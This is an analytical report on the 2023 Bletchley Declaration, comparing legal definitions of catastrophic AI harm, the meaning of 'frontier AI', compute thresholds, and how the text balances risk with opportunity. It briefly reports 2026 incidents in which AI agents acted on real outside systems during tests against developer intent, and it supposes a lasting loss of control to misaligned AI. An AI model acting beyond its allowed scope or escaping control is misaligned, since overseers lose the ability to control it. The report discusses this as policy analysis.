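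*Frontier AI* explains why capabilities that are poorly understood are hard to predict. Programmers can predict what ordinary software will do from the instructions they write. Developers of a frontier model specify only a learning process, which produces hundreds of billions of numbers that do not correspond neatly to human concepts. Developers and users have often discovered what a model can do only after its release. By accepting that capabilities are hard to predict, the governments in effect accepted that tests before release might miss something.

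### How much harm is catastrophic?

The declaration sets no threshold for catastrophic harm and does not specify the kind of harm. In their introduction, the British included physical, psychological and economic harms, whether to a single person or the whole world. Laws and official scales in two of the signatory countries are more specific, but they differ greatly from one another.

California sets the lowest threshold of the three considered here. Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to be open about their safety measures. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion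 in property damage, in a single incident.

The kind of incident matters as well as the size. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

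The act excludes some harms, including those from lawful federal government activity and from information that people could readily find elsewhere. It also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. From 2027 a state department must review that definition every year, but the act does not require a similar review of the figures for deaths and damage.

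California needed figures because legal duties depend on them, and a company has to be able to tell whether it is breaking the law. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The declaration imposes no duty that begins when a harm becomes catastrophic, so the governments could leave the word undefined. Leaving it undefined also made agreement easier, because no country had to accept another's number.

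The United States Congress set a much higher bar in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act did not pass as a separate bill. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists its last major action on 13 December, when it was still before the Senate, but a version became law ten days later as part of a larger defence act. PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management*, a guide updated in May 2026, still describes these provisions as current law.

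The federal definition has no numbers either, but "human civilization" and "global scale" rule out most disasters. The bill's definition also included events that would "destroy" civilisation. The enacted text omits that word and defines existential risk separately, limiting it to human extinction. Its examples of threats include "intentional or accidental" ones from emerging technologies, and the declaration used a similar pairing ten months later.

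The British scale lies in between. The *National Risk Register* gives more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or a cost in the tens of billions of pounds as indicators for the catastrophic grade. The indicators for the significant grade start at 201 deaths and a cost in the billions. These figures are guides, not strict thresholds. Assessors score each event on seven dimensions, including essential services and the environment, and combine the results.

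The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) keeps the same five grades. It also shows that deaths do not always determine the grade. The government has raised the failure of water supplies to catastrophic because new analysis found much larger effects on essential services.

On deaths alone, an incident that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold, count as moderate in Britain, and fall far short of the American federal definition. All three governments could use the word "catastrophic" in good faith, and the declaration gives no way to choose between their definitions.

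### Three cases

The differences are easier to see with examples. The details below are invented.

In the hospital case, criminals use a frontier model to write malware and shut down the computers of forty British hospitals for a week. Thirty patients die, fifteen more are seriously injured, and the damage comes to £400 million. In the pandemic case, terrorists without specialist training follow a model's instructions to make a new virus, which kills two million people worldwide. In the control case, governments and companies spend ten years handing finance, supply chains and public administration to AI systems whose goals turn out to differ from what people wanted. People can't take the decisions back, although no one has died as a direct result.

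| Case | Declaration | California's SB 53 | US act of 2022 | British risk scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Serious, perhaps catastrophic | No | No | Probably moderate |
| Pandemic | Catastrophic | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic |
| Lasting loss of control | Probably catastrophic | Probably not | Probably yes | Not graded |

The hospital attack is deliberate, and the declaration names cybersecurity as an area of special concern. The harm is clearly serious, but each government could decide for itself whether it was catastrophic.

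The attack does not meet the Californian act's thresholds, because it killed or seriously injured 45 people and caused well under $1 billion in damage. Even with higher numbers it would not qualify, because the criminals directed it themselves and the act covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If they had instead released an AI agent that chose its own targets, six more victims would bring the incident under the act.

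The attack would not set back civilisation, so it does not meet the federal definition of global catastrophic risk. The same law has a broader category, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which includes the systemic failure of critical infrastructure. An attack that closed every hospital in a country might qualify. Britain's National Risk Register rates cyber-attacks on infrastructure as moderate, though the rating averages several kinds of attack. Some attacks were still rated moderate in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that rating for an attack on water infrastructure that could cause up to 200 deaths.

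The pandemic is easy to classify as catastrophic harm. It is deliberate and comes from biotechnology, the declaration's other area of special concern. Its two million deaths are a catastrophe on any of the scales. The federal law lists severe global pandemics among its examples, and the British register puts both pandemics and larger-scale chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks in the top grade.

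Even here the Californian act has conditions that the declaration lacks. It would not count the risk, however many people died, if the model had only repeated instructions that anyone could find in a similar form online. *Frontier AI* noted in 2023 that studies had not yet tested whether models added anything to what people could already do with a web search. The declaration has no explicit exception for information already available online, but a government could argue that the resulting harm did not stem from the model's capabilities.

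Suppose instead that scientists made the virus with a model's help while working on a vaccine, and that it escaped from their laboratory. Under the declaration, the harm would be unintentional but just as catastrophic. The Californian definition probably would not apply, because the model had helped with medical research rather than with a weapon.

The definitions differ most over a lasting loss of control. The declaration's wording fits this outcome well, because the loss is unintentional and results from a failure of alignment. The only doubt is whether it counts as harm. Most people would surely call a permanent loss of control over public life a catastrophe in itself, but a government could argue that a population that remained safe and prosperous had not suffered catastrophic harm, and nothing in the declaration rules out that reading.

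The Californian act requires a single incident with victims or property damage, and a slow handover of control has neither. Its provision on models that evade control does not clearly apply either, because people gave the control away. The federal definition fits better, because the loss of control could well "set back human civilization", though it would not be an existential risk as the law defines one. The British scale does not apply because it is for sudden emergencies. The UK government classes the evolving impact of AI as a "chronic" risk and assesses it by a separate method.

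In 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents had acted on real outside computer systems during tests, which nobody had intended. Where the agents pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not want, the events fit the declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", because it sets no minimum level of harm. Under California's act, by contrast, loss of control counts in itself as a reportable safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

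## What "frontier AI" covers

The declaration's sentences on misuse, control and catastrophic harm concern the "frontier" of AI. The governments took their definition largely from one that British officials had published in September, but changed it in ways that made it wider and harder to apply.

### A company term in a government text

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper from July 2023, used "frontier AI" for "highly capable foundation models" that could pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. That month, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, they reserved the term for large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing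 models", a definition that, taken literally, excluded every product already on the market.

The UK government used similar wording in its introduction to the summit but wrote "match or exceed", which also covered the leading models of the day. Its discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, named the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

| Text | General-purpose models | Narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summit introduction, September | Models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks" and match or exceed today's best | "In some cases", alongside the frontier |
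| October draft | No definition in the published excerpts | "In some cases", alongside the frontier |
| Final declaration | Adds "including foundation models"; "can perform" becomes "could perform" | "Relevant specific narrow AI", inside the definition |

The words "including foundation models" change little, since the glossary in the British introduction already described frontier models as "most often foundation models". The word "including" implies that other kinds of model might qualify, so the term could still apply if the technology changes.

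"Could perform" is wider than "can perform" because it includes abilities that nobody has yet seen a model use. The UK government noted in its discussion paper that people can cheaply give a finished model new abilities, for example by connecting it to a web browser or to software that lets it act in several steps. But negotiators may also have made the change only out of caution, as with the "may" in the sentence on misuse and control.

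The treatment of narrow AI changed most. The introduction and the October draft both named two sources of risk, the frontier of general-purpose AI and, in some cases, narrow AI. In the final text, the governments wrote of the frontier "of AI" and included the narrow systems in its definition, between dashes. The discussion paper had excluded from frontier AI the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, the Go-playing AlphaGo and the image generator DALL·E 3, because none of them could perform as wide a variety of tasks as frontier models. Its diagram of the summit's scope showed dangerous narrow AI as a separate category.

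Later paragraphs refer to "frontier AI" without defining it again, so the merged definition applies to them too. A university group that builds a protein-design tool could therefore count as a frontier developer and bear the special responsibility that goes with it. AlphaFold would qualify only if it were "relevant" and "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", and the declaration has no test for either.

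### Must a narrow system be advanced?

The definition ends "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the narrow systems are mentioned between dashes, these closing words grammatically apply only to the general-purpose models. A narrow system could then be old and simple and still count. For example, a small model from 2018 that predicts which molecules are poisonous could count because someone could use it to look for new poisons, even though it is far behind the best systems of 2023. But recruitment software that discriminates also causes harm, and if it counted too, "frontier" would mean very little. Only the word "relevant" excludes such software, and the governments did not specify what a system had to be relevant to.

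If the closing words also apply to narrow systems, the definition excludes the old model, but the comparison becomes strange because a program that only designs proteins can't match a general-purpose model's full range of capabilities. One would have to compare it with the best systems in its own field. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids the problem by defining frontier AI as models at the frontier "in general-purpose or specialized domains".

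The drafting history favours the looser reading. British officials included narrow AI in the summit because it might be dangerous, whether or not it was advanced, and explained that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be. The signatories may not have noticed the ambiguity, because in biotechnology, one of the two fields that especially concerned them, the most dangerous tools are probably also among the most advanced.

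### Which day is "today"?

In a dated document, "today" normally means the document's own date, which would fix the standard at November 2023. The word "exceed" also supports this reading. If the standard rose with every new release, no model on the market could exceed it, and the word would apply only to models still in development.

The case for reading "frontier AI" as a moving standard is that frontiers move. The British introduction promised work on where the frontier was and "where it may advance to", and many later writers also use the term for a frontier that moves. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, describes them as the most advanced models "at a given time". *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) calls the frontier a "moving capability boundary". As that paper reports it, the definition in AI companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit closely follows the declaration's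 but refers simply to "the most advanced models".

The two readings now produce very different lists. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to the group's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so it is the natural standard of comparison for November 2023. The table compares it with later models and one contemporary. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the trained numbers, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

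| Model | Released | Weights | Index score | Frontier by the standard of November 2023? | By the standard of spring 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | Open | 113 | No | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Closed | 126 | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | Open | 131 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | Open | 133 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | Open | 152 | Yes | Doubtful |
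| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Closed | 159 | Yes | Yes |

The scores are estimates, and GPT-4's could plausibly be anywhere from 122 to 134, but on the fixed reading the category now includes many models, some of which are cheap to run. Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. GPT-4's level is much older than that, so a hobbyist can now run at home what counted as frontier AI in 2023. Small models have also kept improving. In August 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reported that Qwen 3.8 27B scored within one point of a much larger open model, more than sixty times its size, on a different index.

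The threshold for frontier AI may be even lower than GPT-4. The discussion paper also gave Claude as an example, and Claude 2, that summer's version, scores just under 120. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from June 2024, has the same score.

If the threshold moves as models improve, only a handful of models qualify. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were all within about three points of GPT-5.5 Pro, though newer models have since overtaken this group. Kimi K2.6 was about eight points behind. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The declaration does not specify how close a model must come to "match" the leaders.

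Neither reading works well for safety. The fixed reading would eventually apply the signatories' special concern to software that runs on ordinary computers, while the moving one would drop GPT-4 from the category even though it is just as capable of harm as it was in 2023. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* describes "frontier AI" as a very helpful term for the most advanced models of a given moment, but warns that AI governance should not deal only with those models.

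Later definitions add a time limit to try to make the moving standard workable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts general-purpose models and systems as frontier AI if they are no more than a year behind the best. It also quotes the Frontier Model Forum's current definition, a model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months". On Epoch's index, the best model that had been out for at least a year in late April 2026 was OpenAI's o3, which scored 147. Kimi K2.6 would meet the Forum's definition, but Gemma 3 would not.

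*Frontier AI Regulation* instead defines frontier AI by how dangerous it is, so a model could leave the category when society's defences improved, not simply because a better model came out. The declaration's definition has no test for danger for general-purpose models, which only have to be capable.

### The case for a narrow scope

The British explained the limit in the summit introduction. They thought "a small set of potential harms" was most likely to arise at the frontier, chiefly through misuse and loss of control, and that these harms were new enough to need separate discussion. Other bodies were already working on the rest, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 group of rich democracies.

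Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found this reasoning sound. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by CSIS, he described the scope as precise and pointed out that existing forums either focused on other aspects of AI or included mainly advanced economies. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, among them China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, belonged to none of the three main forums. A summit on bias or privacy would also have brought in new countries, but they would have discussed questions that others had already negotiated. In *Securing the Future of GenAI*, Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) find that earlier international agreements covered every issue the declaration calls critically important except deceptive content. They think its attention to frontier AI sets the declaration apart.

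A narrow scope also places the main burden on very few companies. The discussion paper estimated that developing the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds, and that this would rise to hundreds of millions or billions. Only a few well-funded organisations could build these models, while many smaller firms made products based on them. Governments can question a dozen developers more easily than every business that uses a chatbot.

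### The critics and the hosts' reply

In July 2023, Andrew Strait, then an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, criticized the phrase "frontier model". According to Infosecurity Magazine, he called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that let models already in use escape rules and scrutiny. Other critics thought the companies were using the concept to delay regulation and exempt their current products from it.

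Strait made the remark before the British published their definition. His complaint about existing models was fair when the companies' definition covered only models that "exceed" everything available, but the change to "match or exceed" largely resolved it. His complaint about a moving target still holds, because "today's" can have both meanings.

The institute made a fuller case in September in *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023). The paper accepted "frontier AI" as convenient shorthand but said there was no agreed way to decide whether a model qualified. Some people in the industry claimed that no deployed model did. The paper called the frontier "a poor target for regulation" because of this uncertainty and because the frontier keeps moving. It also argued that risk depends heavily on where people use a system, so one far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm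 in a new setting.

The argument about context is harder to answer than the one about definition. A vague term can be good enough for a political statement, but if danger depends on use as well as capability, a better definition of the frontier would still miss some serious risks. According to CSIS, for example, delegates at the summit were generally sceptical of openly released models, and almost all of that scepticism seemed to be aimed at Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 scores 13 points below GPT-4, and the discussion paper had excluded "sub-frontier foundation models" from the summit's scope.

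Some critics object to the word "frontier". Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) connects it with the American frontier, where the idea of land "up for grabs" served to excuse conquest and exploitation. Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) calls for rejecting the term altogether. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* summarises another objection, that the term draws attention away from actual harms and towards hypothetical doomsday scenarios. These arguments bear on what the governments chose to emphasise, but they do not show that the risks at the frontier are unreal.

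The UK government, as host, had expected to be accused of neglecting other risks. It said the focus was "not to minimise the wider societal risks" of AI, such as bias, misinformation and the automation of jobs. It thought existing international processes and each country's own policies were the best way to deal with these, and cited its white paper on AI regulation as the British example. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, replied that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". Her objection exposes a weakness in the government's argument, because leaving risks to other processes is reasonable only if those processes address them.

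### Was it cheap to agree?

The scope may have made the declaration easier to sign for countries that had no frontier developers. No government is known to have given this reason, so this is an inference from where the affected developers were based. The discussion paper's three examples of frontier AI all came from American companies, and Davies and Birtwistle noted that leading developers were in only a few jurisdictions. When Kenya or Chile accepted that such developers had a special responsibility, it fell almost entirely on foreign firms. A similar sentence about recruitment software or facial recognition would have concerned companies, and often public agencies, in every signatory country.

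Having no AI developers to protect can't fully explain why countries signed, because the United States, Britain and China had developers to protect and signed too. The text was also non-binding, so every country gave up little by signing. And a country without an AI industry has its own reason to worry about frontier AI, since a pandemic or cyber-attack can reach it from abroad while it has no authority over the company whose model helped cause it.

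The term may also affect more countries now than it did in 2023. If the frontier is fixed at 2023 capabilities, France now has frontier developers that it arguably lacked then, because Mistral's Medium 3 scores 135 on Epoch's index, well above GPT-4. The term also includes narrow AI, so it extends to any country with laboratories that build powerful biological tools.

### Counting operations

Laws need a more precise definition than "today's most advanced models", and legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, but a model's capabilities become clear only afterwards. Epoch AI considers training compute a useful proxy for capability.

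Maldonado compares the main laws in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York amended its law in March 2026 to follow California's wording, and Illinois uses the same threshold.

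The European law is closer to the declaration because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models and uses its numerical threshold only as a first indication. The Commission can change that threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's law relies on its figure alone, which stays the same until the legislature changes it.

The figure of 10^26 comes from an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the declaration came out. No model on the market had reached it at the time. The order also set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so it covered one kind of narrow AI more precisely than the declaration did.

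Training compute has since become a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10^24, below both thresholds, yet it scores 148 to GPT-4's 126. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 3.8 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold, and scores 138. GPT-5 scores 150, but a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 puts it below that threshold.

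Maldonado gives several reasons for the mismatch. Developers have learned to train models more efficiently. They can also derive a small model from a large one, which keeps much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. And newer "reasoning" models use much of their computing power when they answer questions, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year, as the fixed reading of "today's" does. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed California's threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado proposes a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, which a federal body would update regularly. That would be close to the danger-based definition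 of July 2023, which its proposers admitted was not yet precise enough for binding rules.

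## How the text pairs risk with opportunity and everyday harms

The Bletchley Declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm comes after 436 words, more than a third of the text. Nearly half of those words are about how AI could benefit people.

### Two paragraphs of promise

The Bletchley Declaration begins with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI. In the second sentence, the governments affirm that "to realise this", AI should be safe, so they present safety as a condition for getting the benefits before they mention any danger. The UK government used the same logic in its September introduction to the summit, where it started with "transformational" opportunities and argued that to seize them "we must grip the risks".

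Milligan and Deutsch quoted an earlier version of that second sentence from the October draft: "For the common good, AI must be designed, developed, deployed, and used" in a way that is "human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible". In the final text, "must" became "should" and "the common good" became "the good of all". Officials also moved "safe" out of the list and into its own phrase, "in a manner that is safe", ahead of the other qualities. These changes turned a requirement into a recommendation but made safety more prominent. Officials still used "must" in the seventh paragraph, which says safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle".

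The second paragraph names seven areas of daily life where people already use AI, including housing and justice. It then lists "transformative opportunities", including better health services and education, food security and clean energy. It ends with the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations targets for 2030 on poverty, health and other matters.

### Everyday harms, in words from New Delhi

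The third paragraph begins "Alongside these opportunities" and states that AI poses "significant risks, including in those domains of daily life". These are the seven domains just listed, so schools, courts and employers appear both as places where AI is in use and as places where it may do harm. The governments give no example of such harm. Harris (2023) gave several in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on the day the declaration came out, including an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm and a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

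The paragraph lists matters that need attention, including human rights, fairness, human oversight, bias and privacy, rather than giving examples. Fortune (2023) called these "broad strokes" but thought they acknowledged many people's concerns about the immediate impact of AI. The list is broad partly because the drafters took it almost word for word from the declaration that leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted in New Delhi in September 2023. The copy kept by the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has the same eleven items in the same order, except that "biases" became "bias mitigation" at Bletchley. As a result, a paragraph about harms consists largely of principles and remedies, such as transparency and regulation.

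The verb also changed. The leaders in New Delhi wrote that these matters "must be addressed", while the governments at Bletchley welcomed "the recognition" that they need to be addressed.

The declaration adds one subject that the G20 passage lacks, the use of AI to manipulate content or generate deceptive content. The governments "note the potential for unforeseen risks" from it. The word "unforeseen" is odd, because in the autumn of 2023 Harris was already describing women whose abusive partners threatened them with faked explicit photographs.

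The governments are much firmer in the paragraph's last sentence, where they call all these issues "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". In the next paragraph, on frontier AI, they call "deepening our understanding" of the risks and of possible actions "especially urgent". Taken literally, this wording means they were more ready to act on bias and privacy than on catastrophe. That may be because people knew much more about bias than about catastrophic risk in 2023. But the declaration sets out no programme for everyday harms. The governments welcome efforts on them in "existing fora and other relevant initiatives", and reserve their own agenda, in the eighth paragraph, for frontier risk.

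### "Pro-innovation and proportionate"

In the fifth paragraph, the governments return to opportunity when they discuss regulation. They write that countries "should consider the importance of" a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". This wording puts the benefits first, since regulators are meant to maximise them but only take the risks into account.

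This sentence also draws on what the G20 leaders wrote in New Delhi. They said they "will pursue" a pro-innovation approach and described the benefits and risks in nearly the same words. The G20 passage does not include "proportionate", a word the UK government favoured. The government had published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* in March 2023 and, in the related consultation, described its contents as a "proportionate and pro-innovation framework".

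The UK government therefore got its own regulatory vocabulary into the declaration, though in a weak form. Countries "should consider the importance of" the approach, which is weaker than "will pursue" because a government can consider it and still regulate strictly. The next sentence allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk", which the EU's AI law relies on, so it may have been included for the Europeans' benefit.

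The sixth paragraph deals with the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to digital technology. The governments "welcome development-orientated approaches and policies" that could help developing countries build their abilities in AI. They don't promise money or technology, or name an organization to do the work.

### Counting the words

The ten paragraphs contain 1,135 words, counted by hand without the title, the list of countries or the footnote. Each hyphenated compound counts as one word, and each sentence is assigned to a single subject.

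| Subject | Where it appears | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | Paragraph 4, the last sentence of 5, and 7 to 9 | 515 | 45% |
| Opportunity and development | Paragraphs 1 and 2, the "pro-innovation" sentence, the digital-divide sentence, and the first sentence of 10 | 375 | 33% |
| General cooperation | The rest of paragraphs 5, 6 and 10 | 139 | 12% |
| Everyday harms | Paragraph 3 | 106 | 9% |

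Some sentences could be counted under a different subject. The 71-word sentence in the tenth paragraph mentions both the "transformative positive potential" of AI and research on frontier safety, and without it the share for opportunity falls to 27%. The opening paragraphs also contain calls for safety, and the paragraph on frontier AI mentions disinformation. Counting any of these differently would not change the order of the two largest subjects.

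Frontier risk takes up the most words in the declaration, mainly because the governments wrote at length about what to do. About two thirds of the 515 words on frontier risk concern cooperation, developers' responsibilities, the agenda and research. The paragraph that describes the danger has 181 words, fewer than the 211 in the two opening paragraphs, and the sentence on catastrophic harm has 22.

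### When the scope widened

In September the British had planned to leave misinformation, bias and the mass automation of work to others. The governments later included bias, and misinformation in the form of deceptive content, among the issues they called "critically important", but they left out job losses. The word "employment" appears only in the list of areas where people use AI, and a reader would more naturally connect it with recruitment software than with unemployment.

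*U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, a TIME article (Perrigo, 2023), quotes Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's influence. Kak said the summit's scope seemed to have shifted late in the process to include nearer-term risks, and she welcomed this. Early signals had suggested an event "almost entirely focused" on distant harms. Her main lesson from the declaration was that the near term needed attention and was "not disconnected from the long-term".

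The summit's papers support that impression. The introduction of 25 September still had the old division of labour. On 12 October, an official preparatory meeting pressed for a change. *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023), the British Academy's summary of the meeting, warned that a focus on speculative, long-term risks might undermine public confidence that anyone was dealing with present ones. When the UK government published the programme on 16 October, the first day included a roundtable on election disruption, bias, crime and global inequalities. One meeting is unlikely to have changed the programme in four days, so the pressure had probably been building for longer.

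The Americans wanted a wide scope too. Harris argued in a speech that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals, but she gave it too late to affect the wording. In a video published with Perrigo's article, a speaker who is evidently Harris describes requiring some appreciation of that full spectrum as part of the American role "in these meetings". If the remark also applies to the negotiations, the paragraph on everyday harms was partly an American request.

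None of this shows when the paragraph was written, because the published excerpts of the October draft do not mention everyday harms. A British official could have copied the G20 wording into the earliest draft, since it was available from the first week or so of the talks.

The old division of labour also remained. The British kept the passage about other forums in the web version of their introduction until the eve of the summit.

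### What Britain wanted anyway

The draft included hopeful language by 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch found the phrase "transformative opportunities" in it, linked to health, education, science and clean energy. The final text also mentions food security, biodiversity and climate.

Donelan, the technology secretary, put the case for optimism more strongly than the declaration does. At a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters on the eve of the summit, she told technology industry guests that the biggest risk was "missing out on all these incredible opportunities". She said that if the government terrified people too much, or failed to deal with the risks, the health service and the transport network would not adopt AI, and AI could not help with climate change or food inequality.

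Donelan had an obvious reason to say this to that audience. Perrigo writes that the government was trying to look serious about risk while showing companies that Britain was open for business. But the September introduction, written for a general audience, makes the same argument in calmer language, so the declaration's balance of risk and opportunity was not simply a concession by a host who wanted only a warning.

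### Did the pairing dilute the warning?

There is a reasonable case that it did. The harm sentence is short and deep in the text, and the advice on regulation favours benefits. The governments also never say what should happen if benefit and safety conflict, because they treat safety as the way to obtain the benefit. A summit roundtable on 1 November, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was franker. According to its summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the properties of AI that create the benefits also create the risks, and the promise of benefits "should not be a reason to skip or rush safety testing", a warning with no equivalent in the declaration.

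But the hopeful passages do not qualify the harm sentence. The governments never write that the benefits outweigh the danger or make it less likely, and a country that accepts all of the first two paragraphs has still accepted that there is potential for catastrophe. The drafting dates also count against the idea that the hopeful passages softened the warning. The 16 October draft contained both the "transformative opportunities" and the claim that AI systems might seek influence. The warning became weaker later, when officials rewrote the danger paragraph itself.

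Attention to everyday harms probably did not displace attention to frontier risks either. In the chair's summary, the UK government reported "a range of views" on which risks should come first. Many participants wanted current harms tackled with the same urgency as frontier risks and noted that work on one did not exclude work on the other. They still regarded misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". The UK recorded this disagreement over priorities even though a host would naturally prefer to report harmony. And if participants at the British Academy's meeting were right about public confidence, ignoring bias would have made the declaration's warning about catastrophe less credible.

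The argument that the declaration dilutes its warning about risk is strongest on regulation, but a comparison with the G20's New Delhi declaration weakens it even there. Fifteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley, and the EU, belong to the G20. They had already promised in New Delhi to pursue a pro-innovation approach, and at Bletchley they agreed only that countries should consider one.

### Was it the price of a broad agreement?

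On another reading, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria needed the passages on opportunity, development and daily life to accept the rest. Britain plainly valued their support. The UK government's press release (2023) lists Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria among the countries endorsing the text.

The borrowed wording is the best evidence for this. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) includes G20 members Brazil, China, India and Indonesia in its assessment of the New Delhi commitment on AI. Officials from these four countries had approved the list of concerns and the sentence on innovation only weeks before. They had also approved the G20 section's heading on harnessing AI "Responsibly for Good and for All", a phrase that appears almost unchanged in the declaration's last paragraph. Governments can easily accept language they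 have accepted before, so placing familiar sentences around the new ones on misuse and control would have made the whole text less risky to approve.

China's public position also fits. According to Reuters, Wu defended an equal right to AI for countries of every size at the summit, and Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reports that the delegation wanted developing countries better represented in AI governance. The declaration doesn't mention equal rights, but it uses the word "inclusive" in six of its ten paragraphs.

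The evidence is thinner for Kenya and Nigeria because they are not G20 members. The digital-divide sentence is relevant to their situation, and the chair's summary records concern about developing countries that have little access to the technology but will feel its effects. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa, which the chair's summary mentions but the declaration does not. No public record shows that either government made its consent depend on the programme or the sentence.

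The passages were probably common ground among these governments rather than a concession by Britain. Britain belongs to the G20 and had agreed to the same sentences in New Delhi, it had its own reasons to praise innovation, and it was helping to pay for the African programme. The need to win over the emerging powers also doesn't easily explain why the demand that everyday harms "must be addressed" became softer, because Brazil, China, India and Indonesia had all accepted "must" in September.

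## What the signatories undertook to do

At Bletchley, the governments mainly promised to cooperate, study frontier risks together and make policy at home. The declaration has no budget, no body to check progress and no date except for a meeting in 2024. Other agreements at the summit were more specific, and most of the institutions that exist today came from those agreements or from national decisions.

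### From "welcome" to "resolve"

In the text on the UK government's website, "we" is the subject of twenty main verbs. Seven of them are weak: "welcome" appears three times, "recognise" twice and "note" twice. Noting something only puts on record that it exists, recognising it means accepting it as true, and welcoming it means approving of it. A government can do all three without changing anything. In the weakest sentence, which also adds a qualifier, the governments "note the relevance of cooperation, where appropriate" on common principles and codes of conduct. The G7 had issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that same week. In its summary as chair, the UK government reported that participants expected the code to set a baseline for the leading developers, but the declaration does not mention it.

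Another seven verbs are stronger. The governments "affirm" or "reaffirm" something six times, and critics can quote an affirmed principle if a government later acts differently. They use "encourage" once, to ask someone else to act.

The strongest verb is "resolve", which occurs four times. It is the only one the governments use to state what they themselves intend to do, though an intention is weaker than a duty. The remaining two verb phrases are "are especially concerned" and "look forward".

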